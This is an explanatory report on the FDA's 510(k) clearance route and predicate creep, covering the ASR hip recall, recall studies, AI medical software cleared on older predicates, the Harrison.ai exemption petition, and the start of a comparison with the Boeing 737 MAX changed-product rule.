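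The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need only a comparison with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA before they start selling. Class III devices, such as heart valves, normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. A new device without a predicate starts in class III automatically, even if it is fairly harmless.

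The 510(k) route was created partly for fairness between companies. Without it, a firm that sold a syringe pump in 1975 could have kept selling it, while a competitor introducing an identical pump in 1977 would have needed full approval. FDA's 1986 guidance, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, lists "marketing equity" for such newcomers among the reasons not to judge equivalence too narrowly. By extending the older firm's advantage to newcomers, the route avoids the barrier to entry that an exemption alone can create. The guidance also warns that judging equivalence too broadly would let devices with new risks reach patients without adequate control.

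Under *Premarket approval* in the U.S. Code, a high-risk (class III) device of a type sold before 28 May 1976 needs full approval only once the FDA orders it for that type. The same applies to newer devices that are substantially equivalent. The exemption therefore has no set end date, unlike the EU's exemption for devices with old certificates. The FDA was slow to issue the orders. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a 2009 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that the FDA had cleared 228 class III submissions through the 510(k) route between 2003 and 2007. The GAO wanted the FDA either to move these devices to a lower class or to require full approval.

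### The test for substantial equivalence

FDA reviewers follow a decision chart, which the Digital Medicine Society reproduces in DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart*. The chart amounts to five questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as design, materials and energy source?
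4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. If they do not, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the devices are equivalent?

Suppose a company wants to sell a pain-relief device that sends weak electrical pulses through the skin and is controlled by a phone. It chooses an older stimulator with a knob as its predicate. Both relieve pain, so the intended use is the same. The phone control is a technological difference, but the main safety question is whether the current can become too strong, which reviewers would also ask about the knob. The company can answer this by measuring the current in a laboratory, including when the phone loses its connection. If the results are as good as the predicate's, the FDA clears the device without a trial on patients.

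A stimulator that surgeons implant next to the spine also relieves pain, but it should fail the fourth question if its maker cites the knob-operated device as its predicate. Reviewers would have to ask about infection and broken wires inside the body, and information about the predicate would not answer those questions. A skin stimulator sold as a treatment for epilepsy should fail at an earlier question because its intended use is different.

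Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, summarises the standard as requiring the new device to be at least as safe and effective as its predicate. This standard is relative, so it may be demanding if the predicate has a good clinical record. But if nobody ever tested whether the predicate helps patients, a device can match it and still be useless. The first question in the chart does not prevent this, because a device can be legally marketed without anyone having shown that it helps patients. A predicate may even have been the subject of a class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, which covers defects likely to cause serious harm or death. The law excludes devices that the FDA itself has removed from the market, but most recalls are voluntary.

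### How small steps add up

Once the FDA clears a device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, found from FDA records that the newest predicate was less than five years old in more than three-quarters of cases. If each device in a chain cites a predicate four years older, a device cleared in 2026 may be twelve steps away from the 1976 device that began the chain.

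The gradual change that can build up over such a chain is known as predicate creep. A hypothetical series of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, shows how it could make a machine more autonomous:

| Pump | Change from the pump before |
|---|---|
| A | The nurse sets the flow rate by hand |
| B | The nurse enters a dose and the pump calculates the rate |
| C | The pump warns the nurse if the dose is unusually high |
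| D | The pump reads the patient's blood pressure and suggests a new rate, which the nurse confirms |
| E | The pump changes the rate by itself, within limits that the nurse has set |

All five pumps have the same intended use, and each differs from its predicate in one respect. Yet pump A carries out a nurse's decision, while pump E makes the decision itself. A reviewer who compared E directly with A would ask what happens if the blood pressure reading is wrong, which is not a concern for A. The maker of E can reply that its predicate, pump D, also relies on that reading. But nurses could reject D's absurd suggestions, so D's safety record is weak evidence of how E would perform without a nurse.

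The FDA could stop the chain at E by finding that losing the nurse's check raises a different question of safety. Reviewers can consider this change under the test, but the test has them compare the device with its nearest predicate, so someone has to recognise that this small step matters more than the others.

The purpose of devices can also shift from one comparison to the next. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of software that analyses medical images. One chain starts with QuantX, a program for assessing breast lesions. QuantX was a predicate for Koios DS for Breast, which assesses breast lesions on ultrasound. Koios was then a predicate for EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound. The first two programs assess the same disease and the last two use the same imaging method, but the first and last are for different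 organs and diseases. EchoGo Pro may still work well, and its makers may have had good evidence of their own, but accuracy on breast lesions could not have supplied that evidence.

Performance can also decline gradually. Suppose 3 percent of patients with an implant need another operation within five years, and laboratory tests cannot detect a design that raises this rate by one percentage point. If five successive designs are each that much worse, the rate reaches 8 percent even though every design passed its comparison with the previous one. Random variation would normally make some designs better and others worse, so a steady decline is not inevitable. But manufacturers who rely on a chain of laboratory comparisons are unlikely to notice one.

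### How much easier the route is

The 510(k) route is cheaper and faster than full approval, and manufacturers use it far more often. The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and the figures on submissions and reviews come from FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). MedTech Dive (2026) reported the averages for the first half of 2026, which analysts calculated. US fiscal years begin in October.

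| | 510(k) clearance | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Small business fee, fiscal 2027 | $7,163 | $159,183 |
| Submissions received, fiscal 2025 | 3,966 | 88 |
| Average days to a decision, fiscal 2024 submissions | 144 | 320 |
| Of those, days with the FDA | 75 | 171 |
| Average days to clearance or approval, first half of 2026 | 156 | 599 |

The FDA's figures for full approval include major changes to approved devices, and the review times leave out the few cases that went to an outside panel. The 320-day figure measures time to the FDA's decision, even when the FDA finds the device not approvable. The 599-day figure covers only the 23 devices approved in those six months. A few very slow cases raised that average, which had been about 402 days a year earlier. Overall, full approval takes roughly two to four times as long as clearance by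 comparison with an older device.

Clearance is likely but not automatic. Of the 2024 submissions on which the FDA reached a decision, it found 95 percent substantially equivalent. But companies withdrew 230 others, and the FDA deleted 195 from its files. About 83 percent of all submissions accepted for review ended in clearance.

The largest saving usually comes from avoiding a clinical trial, which can cost far more than the fee. Older estimates suggest that only about a tenth of 510(k) submissions contain clinical data, but a reliable current figure is hard to find. More recent evidence covers heart devices that later had class I recalls. Only 30 of them, or 19 percent, had gone through clinical testing before sale, according to HealthDay's *Before and after market testing rare for cardiovascular devices*. That figure covers both routes, and devices with serious recalls may not be typical.

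These gaps overstate the effect of having a predicate, because heart valves would need a longer review than thermometers under any system. A better comparison is with the De Novo procedure, which is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Its standard fee is $191,020, almost seven times the 510(k) fee, and the FDA aims to decide within 150 days of its own review time, compared with 90 for a 510(k). This comparison is also imperfect, because devices without a predicate are likely to be more novel, but it suggests that a predicate saves a manufacturer substantial time and money even when the risk is moderate. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, and the next company pays the lower fee.

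### The metal-on-metal hip

The ASR, a hip implant made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, is the best-known failure among devices cleared this way. Its metal ball moved in a metal cup. Implants of this type were class III, but surgeons had used some before 1976 and the FDA had not yet ordered full approval for them, so DePuy could have the ASR cleared by comparison. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

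In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh and colleagues traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. Manufacturers had been able to claim equivalence to earlier devices or to parts of them, many of which had reached the market in the same way. At the start of the article, Ardaugh and colleagues complain that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some were no longer in use because they had performed poorly in patients.

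Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, wrote that an Australian joint replacement registry showed a high rate of repeat operations for the implant after nine months, and that the rate later rose sharply. Leland Kim, writing for the University of California, reported that metal-on-metal hips often needed repair surgery at a rate at least four times that of traditional ones.

Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the ASR went on sale, but a small trial could have missed the defect that the Australian registry detected. Suppose 1 percent of patients with an ordinary hip need a repeat operation in the first year, compared with 4 percent of those with the ASR. With 200 patients in each group, the expected numbers of repeat operations would be two and eight, a difference that could be due to chance. With 500 in each group, they would be five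 and twenty, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

The ASR's ancestry shows that a chain of comparisons, however long, cannot replace evidence on patients if nobody collected any at the start. It does not show how often such chains lead to harmful devices, because Ardaugh and colleagues chose to study an implant that was already notorious. The failure was not limited to the American system. Surgeons in Australia also implanted the ASR, although Australian regulators do not use the 510(k) test. In 2016, the FDA ordered manufacturers to seek full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, forty years after Congress gave it the power to do so.

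### Recalls of devices and their predicates

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, criticized the 510(k) process more broadly in a 2011 report requested by the FDA. Its committee concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness because it mostly tested whether they resembled earlier ones. The committee recommended replacing the process with a new system, but did not conclude that devices already on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA kept the process.

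Maisel's analysis for the same committee was fairly reassuring. Among devices cleared from 2003 to 2009, 98.4 percent had not been recalled after one year and 91.5 percent after six. Manufacturing errors caused 28.8 percent of recalls and design problems 28.4 percent. A stricter comparison of designs would do little to prevent manufacturing errors, so only some recalls are evidence about the choice of predicate (the older device used for comparison).

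Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 examined predicates. Kadakia and colleagues, in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), studied 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127, or 44 percent, had relied on a predicate that also had a class I recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a class I recall.

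Those percentages alone don't measure risk, because Kadakia and colleagues began with devices that had failed. To measure risk, they compared devices cleared on the basis of recalled predicates with a matched control group. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 11.4. The absolute risk may still be small. If the controls had a risk of about 1 percent, most devices with recalled predicates would never have a class I recall.

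The second study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen, Stern and colleagues, 2023), covered many more devices, all cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to MedTech Dive, devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 percent more likely than average to be recalled. The average risk in the study was roughly 11.5 percent, which implies a risk of about 21 percent for these devices. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that citing several predicates was also associated with more recalls. Maisel had found the same pattern but warned that such submissions often cover several products at once, which gives them more chances of a recall.

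A device was 0.78 percentage points less likely to be recalled when its newest predicate was one standard deviation older. Maisel had also found that recalled devices tended to have younger predicates. Both findings run against the common worry about devices based on 1970s technology. A likely explanation is that mature products change little and their faults are well known, while young predicates are more common in fields where designs change quickly.

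Neither study can show that relying on a recalled predicate causes later recalls. A new ventilator may copy a faulty valve from its predicate. But ventilators may also have more serious recalls than other devices, whichever predicate the manufacturer cites, because a breakdown can kill. Matching reduces this problem only to the extent that the matched devices are alike. The same company may also have made both devices in a badly run factory, or recalled a whole product family after one investigation.

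Even if a device inherited a fault from its predicate, citing that predicate did not necessarily cause the harm. If the ventilator's maker had named a different predicate and kept the valve, patients would have faced the same danger. The choice of predicate would matter if it led reviewers to ask for different tests or the company to change the design. A comparison of similar devices before and after the FDA began to demand clinical data for them would provide stronger evidence. The association is still useful without proof of cause, because a reviewer who sees that a predicate had a class I recall has good reason to ask what went wrong and whether the new device has the same part.

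### The case for the route

Shapiro considers the route right for most medical devices and says that 98 percent of those needing review before sale use it. A manufacturer that makes a catheter tip slightly softer can show the effect of the change in the laboratory, and a full trial would delay the improvement for little gain. If the FDA had required full approval for all 3,966 submissions in fiscal 2025, its applications for full approval would have risen from 88 to more than 4,000, leaving reviewers less time for the devices that most needed their attention. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study by Everhart and colleagues, told Medical Xpress that the process "energizes innovation and competition" but that more guidance could improve patient safety.

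Defenders also point to recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that, for devices authorised from 2008 to 2017, the probability of a recall within nine years was 12.6 percent for 510(k) devices and 32.0 percent for fully approved ones. For class I recalls, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 6.2 percent of the plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, and 11.4 percent of all other 510(k) devices.

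Comparing the two routes does not show that a lighter review makes devices safer, because fully approved devices include pacemakers and heart valves, whose failures are more dangerous and which doctors and regulators watch more closely. Critics of the lighter review can also misuse the recall totals. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route accounted for 71 percent of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, according to the systematic review, but they made up an even larger share of reviewed devices.

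Full approval has limits too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that won full approval between 2014 and 2023. More than a third had serious recalls, and most features of the devices and their trials did not predict which ones. The researchers concluded that close monitoring after sale is essential. The 510(k) route does not reliably provide this monitoring. In the study of recalled heart devices that HealthDay reported, the FDA had required follow-up studies for about half of the fully approved devices but had not required surveillance after sale for any of the 510(k) devices.

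### Guidance on choosing predicates

The FDA has tried to tighten the route without new legislation. In its 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*, the agency set out how reviewers should apply the test and rejected "split predicates", where a company cites one device for its intended use and another for its technology. A company may still cite several predicates, but one of them must match in both respects. *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018) covers new technology that changes the balance of benefit and risk. A device that is somewhat riskier than its predicate can still pass if it also offers patients more benefit.

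In November 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, to push manufacturers toward newer predicates. Everhart and colleagues found that older predicates were associated with fewer recalls, which suggests that this might not have improved safety. In September 2023 the FDA's draft guidance instead advised manufacturers to choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected, have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use, and have not been recalled because of their design.

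Under a companion draft, the FDA may need clinical data to find two devices equivalent in some cases, such as when the predicate has a newly discovered or increased risk. Reviewers could then ask for evidence from patients for the ventilator if its predicate's valve had failed in hospitals. This would help less with the infusion pumps, because there may be no single predicate with a bad record. The guidance is also non-binding, so a manufacturer can still cite a predicate with a class I recall if the new device passes the legal test.

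## AI medical software cleared on the strength of older software

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, as catheters and infusion pumps do. The maker of a program that looks for tumours on scans may cite an older program that did not use machine learning. Reviewers can read the rules that programmers write for conventional software, but a machine-learning model derives its behaviour from examples, and even its developers often cannot explain why it flagged one scan and not another. The older program's record is therefore weak evidence of the newer one's error rate.

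The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. Of these, IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 (96.2 percent) with a 510(k) number. Another 40 came through the De Novo procedure for devices without a predicate, and 21 through full approval. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

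These figures are approximate. The FDA compiles its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and says it is not comprehensive. The list also counts authorisations rather than products, so the BrightHeart View Classifier appears twice, for May and June 2025. The 96 percent share is close to the 98 percent Shapiro gave for all devices needing review, so the FDA does not seem to send AI down the easier route more often than other technology.

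### Predicates without AI

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, was the first detailed study of what AI devices cite. It covered devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and traced their predicate networks, from each device to the predicate it cited, then to that device's own predicate, and so on. More than a third of the AI devices directly cited a predicate without AI. In some radiology and haematology networks, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. Devices also often had different tasks from their predicates, especially in radiology, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

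Only a few recalls were found that might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, but the devices had been on sale for only a few years, and recalls are a poor way to detect missed diagnoses. A patient with a cracked hip implant goes back to the surgeon, but if a program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the fault may never be reported.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) repeated part of this analysis for 168 devices authorised in 2024. The FDA had cleared 159 of them by comparison with earlier devices, known as predicates. Of the 141 different main predicates, 50 (35 percent) did not use AI. That proportion had hardly fallen since 2021, although manufacturers had many more AI devices to choose from. The predicates without AI had been on the market for a median of only 2.8 years, compared with 1.9 years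 for those with AI. The study probably missed some devices because it used the FDA's list as of May 2025. Robert Kim's law review article *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) counts 235 authorisations for 2024.

"A third" is also less worrying than it sounds. The 2024 study treated a predicate as free of AI if it was not on the FDA's list, which leaves out devices whose summaries do not mention AI. Many AI devices are also hardware with some AI added. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 664 of the 903 devices listed by August 2024 were pure software, so about a quarter were hardware. If a manufacturer adds AI noise reduction to an MRI scanner, the previous model is the obvious predicate, and comparing the two is still useful for assessing the magnet.

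Kim's example, WRDensity, is harder to defend. Cleared in 2020, it uses AI to assess breast density from images. Kim traced its chain of predicates back to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end, and found that some of them did not use AI. Because AI performs WRDensity's main function, a comparison with software that works differently leaves out the part most likely to fail.

### How image-reading software changes its task

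Youssef and colleagues, who traced the chain from breast software to heart software, identified the predicates behind all 98 computer-aided detection programs in the FDA's database by October 2023. They found each program's predicate number in its public summary, looked up that predicate's summary, and repeated this until they reached the first device in the chain.

| Type of software | Programs | Start of the line |
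|---|---|---|
| Triage, which moves urgent scans up the queue | 67 | ContaCT, for blocked arteries in the brain |
| Detection, which marks suspicious areas | 6 | RapidScreen RS-2000, for lung nodules |
| Diagnosis, with or without detection | 25 | QuantX, for breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, for bone fractures |

OsteoDetect, QuantX and ContaCT all used AI, so the problem in these families is that the task changed. Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, cited OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones. Eight breast programs then claimed equivalence to Transpara. In another branch, a program for detecting a collapsed lung cited a fracture detector. Citing OsteoDetect mainly gave Transpara's maker access to the cheaper route. As with the heart software, any useful evidence about Transpara had to come from tests on its own task.

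Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatch among the 67 triage programs, though that depends on how broadly one defines the task. All 67 sort scans by urgency, but only 31 are for the brain, the organ for which the FDA authorised ContaCT.

### ContaCT and its successors

ContaCT, made by the US company Viz.ai, analyses CT scans for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, which can cause a severe stroke. If it detects a possible blockage, it alerts a specialist. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the scan as usual, so if the program misses a blockage, the patient should be no worse off than if it had not been used.

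ContaCT had no predicate, so it went through the De Novo procedure, and the FDA authorised it in February 2018. According to the FDA, Viz.ai submitted a study of 300 CT images that compared the algorithm with two trained neuroradiologists. The company also had to show that the alert notified a specialist sooner than ordinary practice did. It used past radiology reports to work out how long ordinary practice took, according to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a record compiled from FDA data.

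The authorisation created a new class II device type with "special controls", which are requirements that every later product of the type must meet. For triage software, these include a description of the algorithm and the test data, and results showing that the program is accurate and makes triage effective. A later product therefore cannot rely on ContaCT's test results alone.

| | ContaCT, 2018 | StrokeSENS LVO, 2021 | Viz LVO, 2022 |
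|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Viz.ai | Circle Neurovascular Imaging | Viz.ai |
| Route | De Novo | Ordinary 510(k) | Special 510(k) |
| What the maker had to show | That this new kind of software is safe and effective enough for class II | That the program is equivalent to a predicate and meets the special controls | That changes to its own product leave it equivalent |

StrokeSENS LVO does much the same job as ContaCT. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* describes it as software that flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries so that clinicians can see those patients first. Its maker needed accuracy figures for its own algorithm but did not have to persuade the FDA that early alerts were a worthwhile use of software, because the FDA had already accepted that with ContaCT.

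Innolitics notes that ContaCT was later renamed Viz LVO. Viz.ai submitted a changed version in September 2022 through the Special 510(k), a quicker review for changes to a company's own device. The FDA cleared that version in 22 days, according to the database entry *K223042*.

For AI devices authorised in 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days with a predicate and 372 days through De Novo. Citing another company's device may save a company about seven months. However, only nine devices went through De Novo that year, and their greater novelty probably explains some of the gap.

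ContaCT has also served as a precedent for software for conditions other than stroke. In September 2025 the FDA cleared software under the same product code for obstructive hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Each of these programs only sends an alert, and in its description of ContaCT the FDA warns doctors not to rely on the software alone for a diagnosis.

Kim doubts that doctors will keep to such limits. If a triage program's alerts are usually right, doctors may come to treat an alert as a diagnosis. They might also assume that scans without alerts are normal and read them less carefully. The program would then have more influence over treatment than the FDA had considered, and no change test would apply, because nobody had changed the software.

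### What manufacturers report about testing

In the *JAMA Network Open* study that Hayes describes, George Siontis and colleagues looked for evidence behind all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 55.9 percent. For almost a quarter of the devices, the manufacturer stated it had done no such study, and for nearly a fifth, the documents did not specify whether there was one. Only 28.7 percent of the studies had separate results for men and women, and 23.2 percent had results by age group. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation.

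Image-reading programs, where accuracy matters most, were not much better documented. Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of the 98 summaries did not explain how the company had established the right answer for each test image. Seven programs were tested against biopsies, and 27 summaries referred to expert judgement without giving the experts' qualifications. Just 13 programs had a peer-reviewed publication, and only two of those publications were randomised trials. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 29.2 percent of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy).

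The FDA points out that public summaries omit most of what a company may submit, so its reviewers may have seen sensitivity figures that the summaries leave out. But hospitals choosing between two stroke programs have only the summaries, and so do outside researchers who want to check whether the FDA asked for enough evidence.

### Approving updates in advance

AI developers often retrain their models. A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model usually could. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote this into law in 2022. The plan is part of the original submission and describes which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those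 changes later without another submission. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency issued final, nonbinding guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

Suppose a company sells a stroke-alert program that catches 92 percent of blockages. Its plan allows it to retrain the program each year on scans from new scanner models, and to release the new version only if it catches at least 90 percent of blockages in scans not used in training, with no more false alarms than before. The company can release a version that catches 91 percent the same week, but not one that catches 89 percent. If it wants the program to find brain haemorrhages as well, it must make a new submission to the FDA.

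The change test then depends on whether the update is one the FDA has already accepted and whether it has passed the agreed tests. As with planned changes under the EU AI Act, this removes much of the penalty for improving the software.

How well such a plan works depends on the standard it sets. If the company only had to show that each version was at most one percentage point worse than the last, the program could fall from 92 to 87 percent in five updates without breaking the plan. A fixed minimum of 90 percent would block the third update, which would lower the figure to 89 percent. The 2022 law also keeps such updates out of the chain of predicates, because a competitor can cite only the version the FDA cleared, without the later changes.

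Few companies used the plans at first. They appeared in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent), and more than half of those were radiology devices.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to let companies with an earlier clearance for radiology AI add capabilities without a new 510(k) and monitor their products after sale instead (Carey, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The petition covered triage, detection and diagnosis software. PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* lists further conditions, including user training and compliance with the existing special controls.

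Under this argument, the precedent was the manufacturer rather than the device. A company that had once satisfied the FDA with a lung program would have been trusted to develop the next one properly.

The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. It denied the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency was concerned about false results, uneven performance and the limits of monitoring after sale. Most of the more than 45 comments it received opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology warned that some companies might interpret a partial exemption too flexibly, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

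The FDA rejected the precedent in its letter. As quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it argued that one clearance does not show that a company has experience with suitable methods, or that it would follow them for its next device. The agency had looked at every 510(k) it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had an authorised product of this kind.

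Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program got worse. The FDA disagreed, citing screening mammograms. If the program marks a spot as suspicious, the radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the program is right.

In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the holds. It suggests that if even experienced companies always fail at first, the FDA's demands may be the problem. It objects in particular to the expense of studies in which many radiologists read many cases with and without the program, and would prefer tests of the software alone. It also says that change control plans, as the FDA now runs them, do not help with a program that looks for more than 100 findings at once.

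The hold figure supports the FDA's position more than Harrison.ai's. The agency may ask for too much, but Harrison.ai offers no example where the missing evidence did not matter. The exemption would be safe only if companies got their tests right without being asked, and none in this group had. Harrison.ai is more persuasive when it notes that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies drop findings from a product to get it cleared, so nobody knows how many useful functions patients lose.

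### Whether equivalence fits machine learning

Kim thinks the FDA should not review AI by comparing it with older devices at all. The legal test relies partly on shared technological characteristics. Catheters with the same shape and material usually behave the same way, but two neural networks with the same architecture and training data can behave differently because training starts from random values. In an experiment Kim cites, researchers repeatedly reset and retrained the final layer of BERT, a language model, and the accuracy of the resulting models differed by tens of percentage points.

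Kim also sees no clear standard for deciding when an AI device raises different safety questions from its predicate. Many predicates have no AI, and Kim infers from this that the FDA is very permissive. The law requires the agency to request only the information it needs and to consider the least burdensome way of getting it. A 2024 review that Kim cites found disclosed clinical trials for only 3 percent of authorised AI devices.

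Kim goes too far, however, in describing the 510(k) route as having no testing requirements. The holds in the FDA's letter to Harrison.ai were about performance tests, which the agency demanded even though all of those devices had predicates. The special controls for triage software also require such tests. Defenders of the route can therefore accept that resemblance between two neural networks proves little, and answer that the FDA relies on measured accuracy instead.

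This reply is more convincing for some products than for others. The FDA's figure comes from a single product code for detection software. According to Kim, the five largest categories of AI device, which account for nearly half of all authorisations, have no special controls that address AI. Reviewers can still ask for tests of these devices, but they have less basis in the rules for insisting on them.

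The kind of test the FDA accepts also matters. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, in which 70 did worse on images from outside the data used to develop them. Performance fell by five percent or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20 percent for a few. Testing on stored scans from several hospitals could reveal this problem before clearance, without a trial. Finding out whether doctors who use the program make better decisions or become less careful requires studying them at work.

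Kim would require clinical testing for medical AI, and suggests regulating it like drugs or setting up a new FDA centre for it. Trials for all 331 devices authorised in 2025 would be hard to justify, since some only sharpen an image or measure an organ. Trials make more sense where a program's answer could replace a doctor's judgement, which is also where a predicate is least useful, as with the infusion pump that now acts without a nurse's input.

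Generative AI will make such cases more common. The Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised generative device in June 2026. In September, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software still only marks suspected abnormalities.

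The FDA has asked for comments on a framework for generative devices that would consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea and notes that such devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. If the FDA authorises one of the simpler tools through De Novo, competitors will be able to cite it, as they cited ContaCT. The framework would give reviewers a reason to treat a later device that places orders by itself as a new kind of risk, even if it gives the same medical advice.

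## The Boeing 737 MAX and automation approved as a change to an old design

An airliner's type certificate confirms that its design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to amend the certificate rather than apply for a new one. The new model's approval then builds on the old one's, much as a US medical device can be cleared based on its similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate. Boeing took this route with the 737 MAX, and its internal records show why some staff wanted to describe new automation as an addition to an existing function.

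### The changed product rule

The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, determines which version of the safety rules a modified aircraft must meet. Under the older wording in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), a manufacturer could generally choose between the rules in the original certificate and those in force when it applied for the change. The FAA tightened the rule in 2000. According to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), manufacturers were introducing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to existing ones.

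The newest rules now apply by default, but only to part of the aircraft. The US rule *Designation of applicable regulations* (eCFR) requires the applicant to show that "the change and areas affected by the change" comply with the rules in force on the date of application. If a manufacturer puts new wingtips on a 1990 aircraft, the wingtips and the wing must meet today's rules, but the cabin doors may have to meet only the 1990 rules.

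A manufacturer can also ask to use an older rule for a part it has changed if the change is not significant, or if meeting the newest rule would add little to safety or be impractical. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, summarises these grounds. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA has to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

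Unlike the EU AI Act's exemption, the rule lets a manufacturer carry an old requirement over to a new model, and from that model to the next.

### The 737 from 1967 to the MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967. It certified the MAX, the thirteenth model and part of the fourth generation, in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing came to build the MAX. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. In 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing then decided to fit new engines to the 737, which was faster and cheaper than developing a new aircraft.

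Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the 737 MAX and the previous generation. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the newest rules applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. Boeing obtained exceptions to about 40 regulations. The final aircraft had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012.

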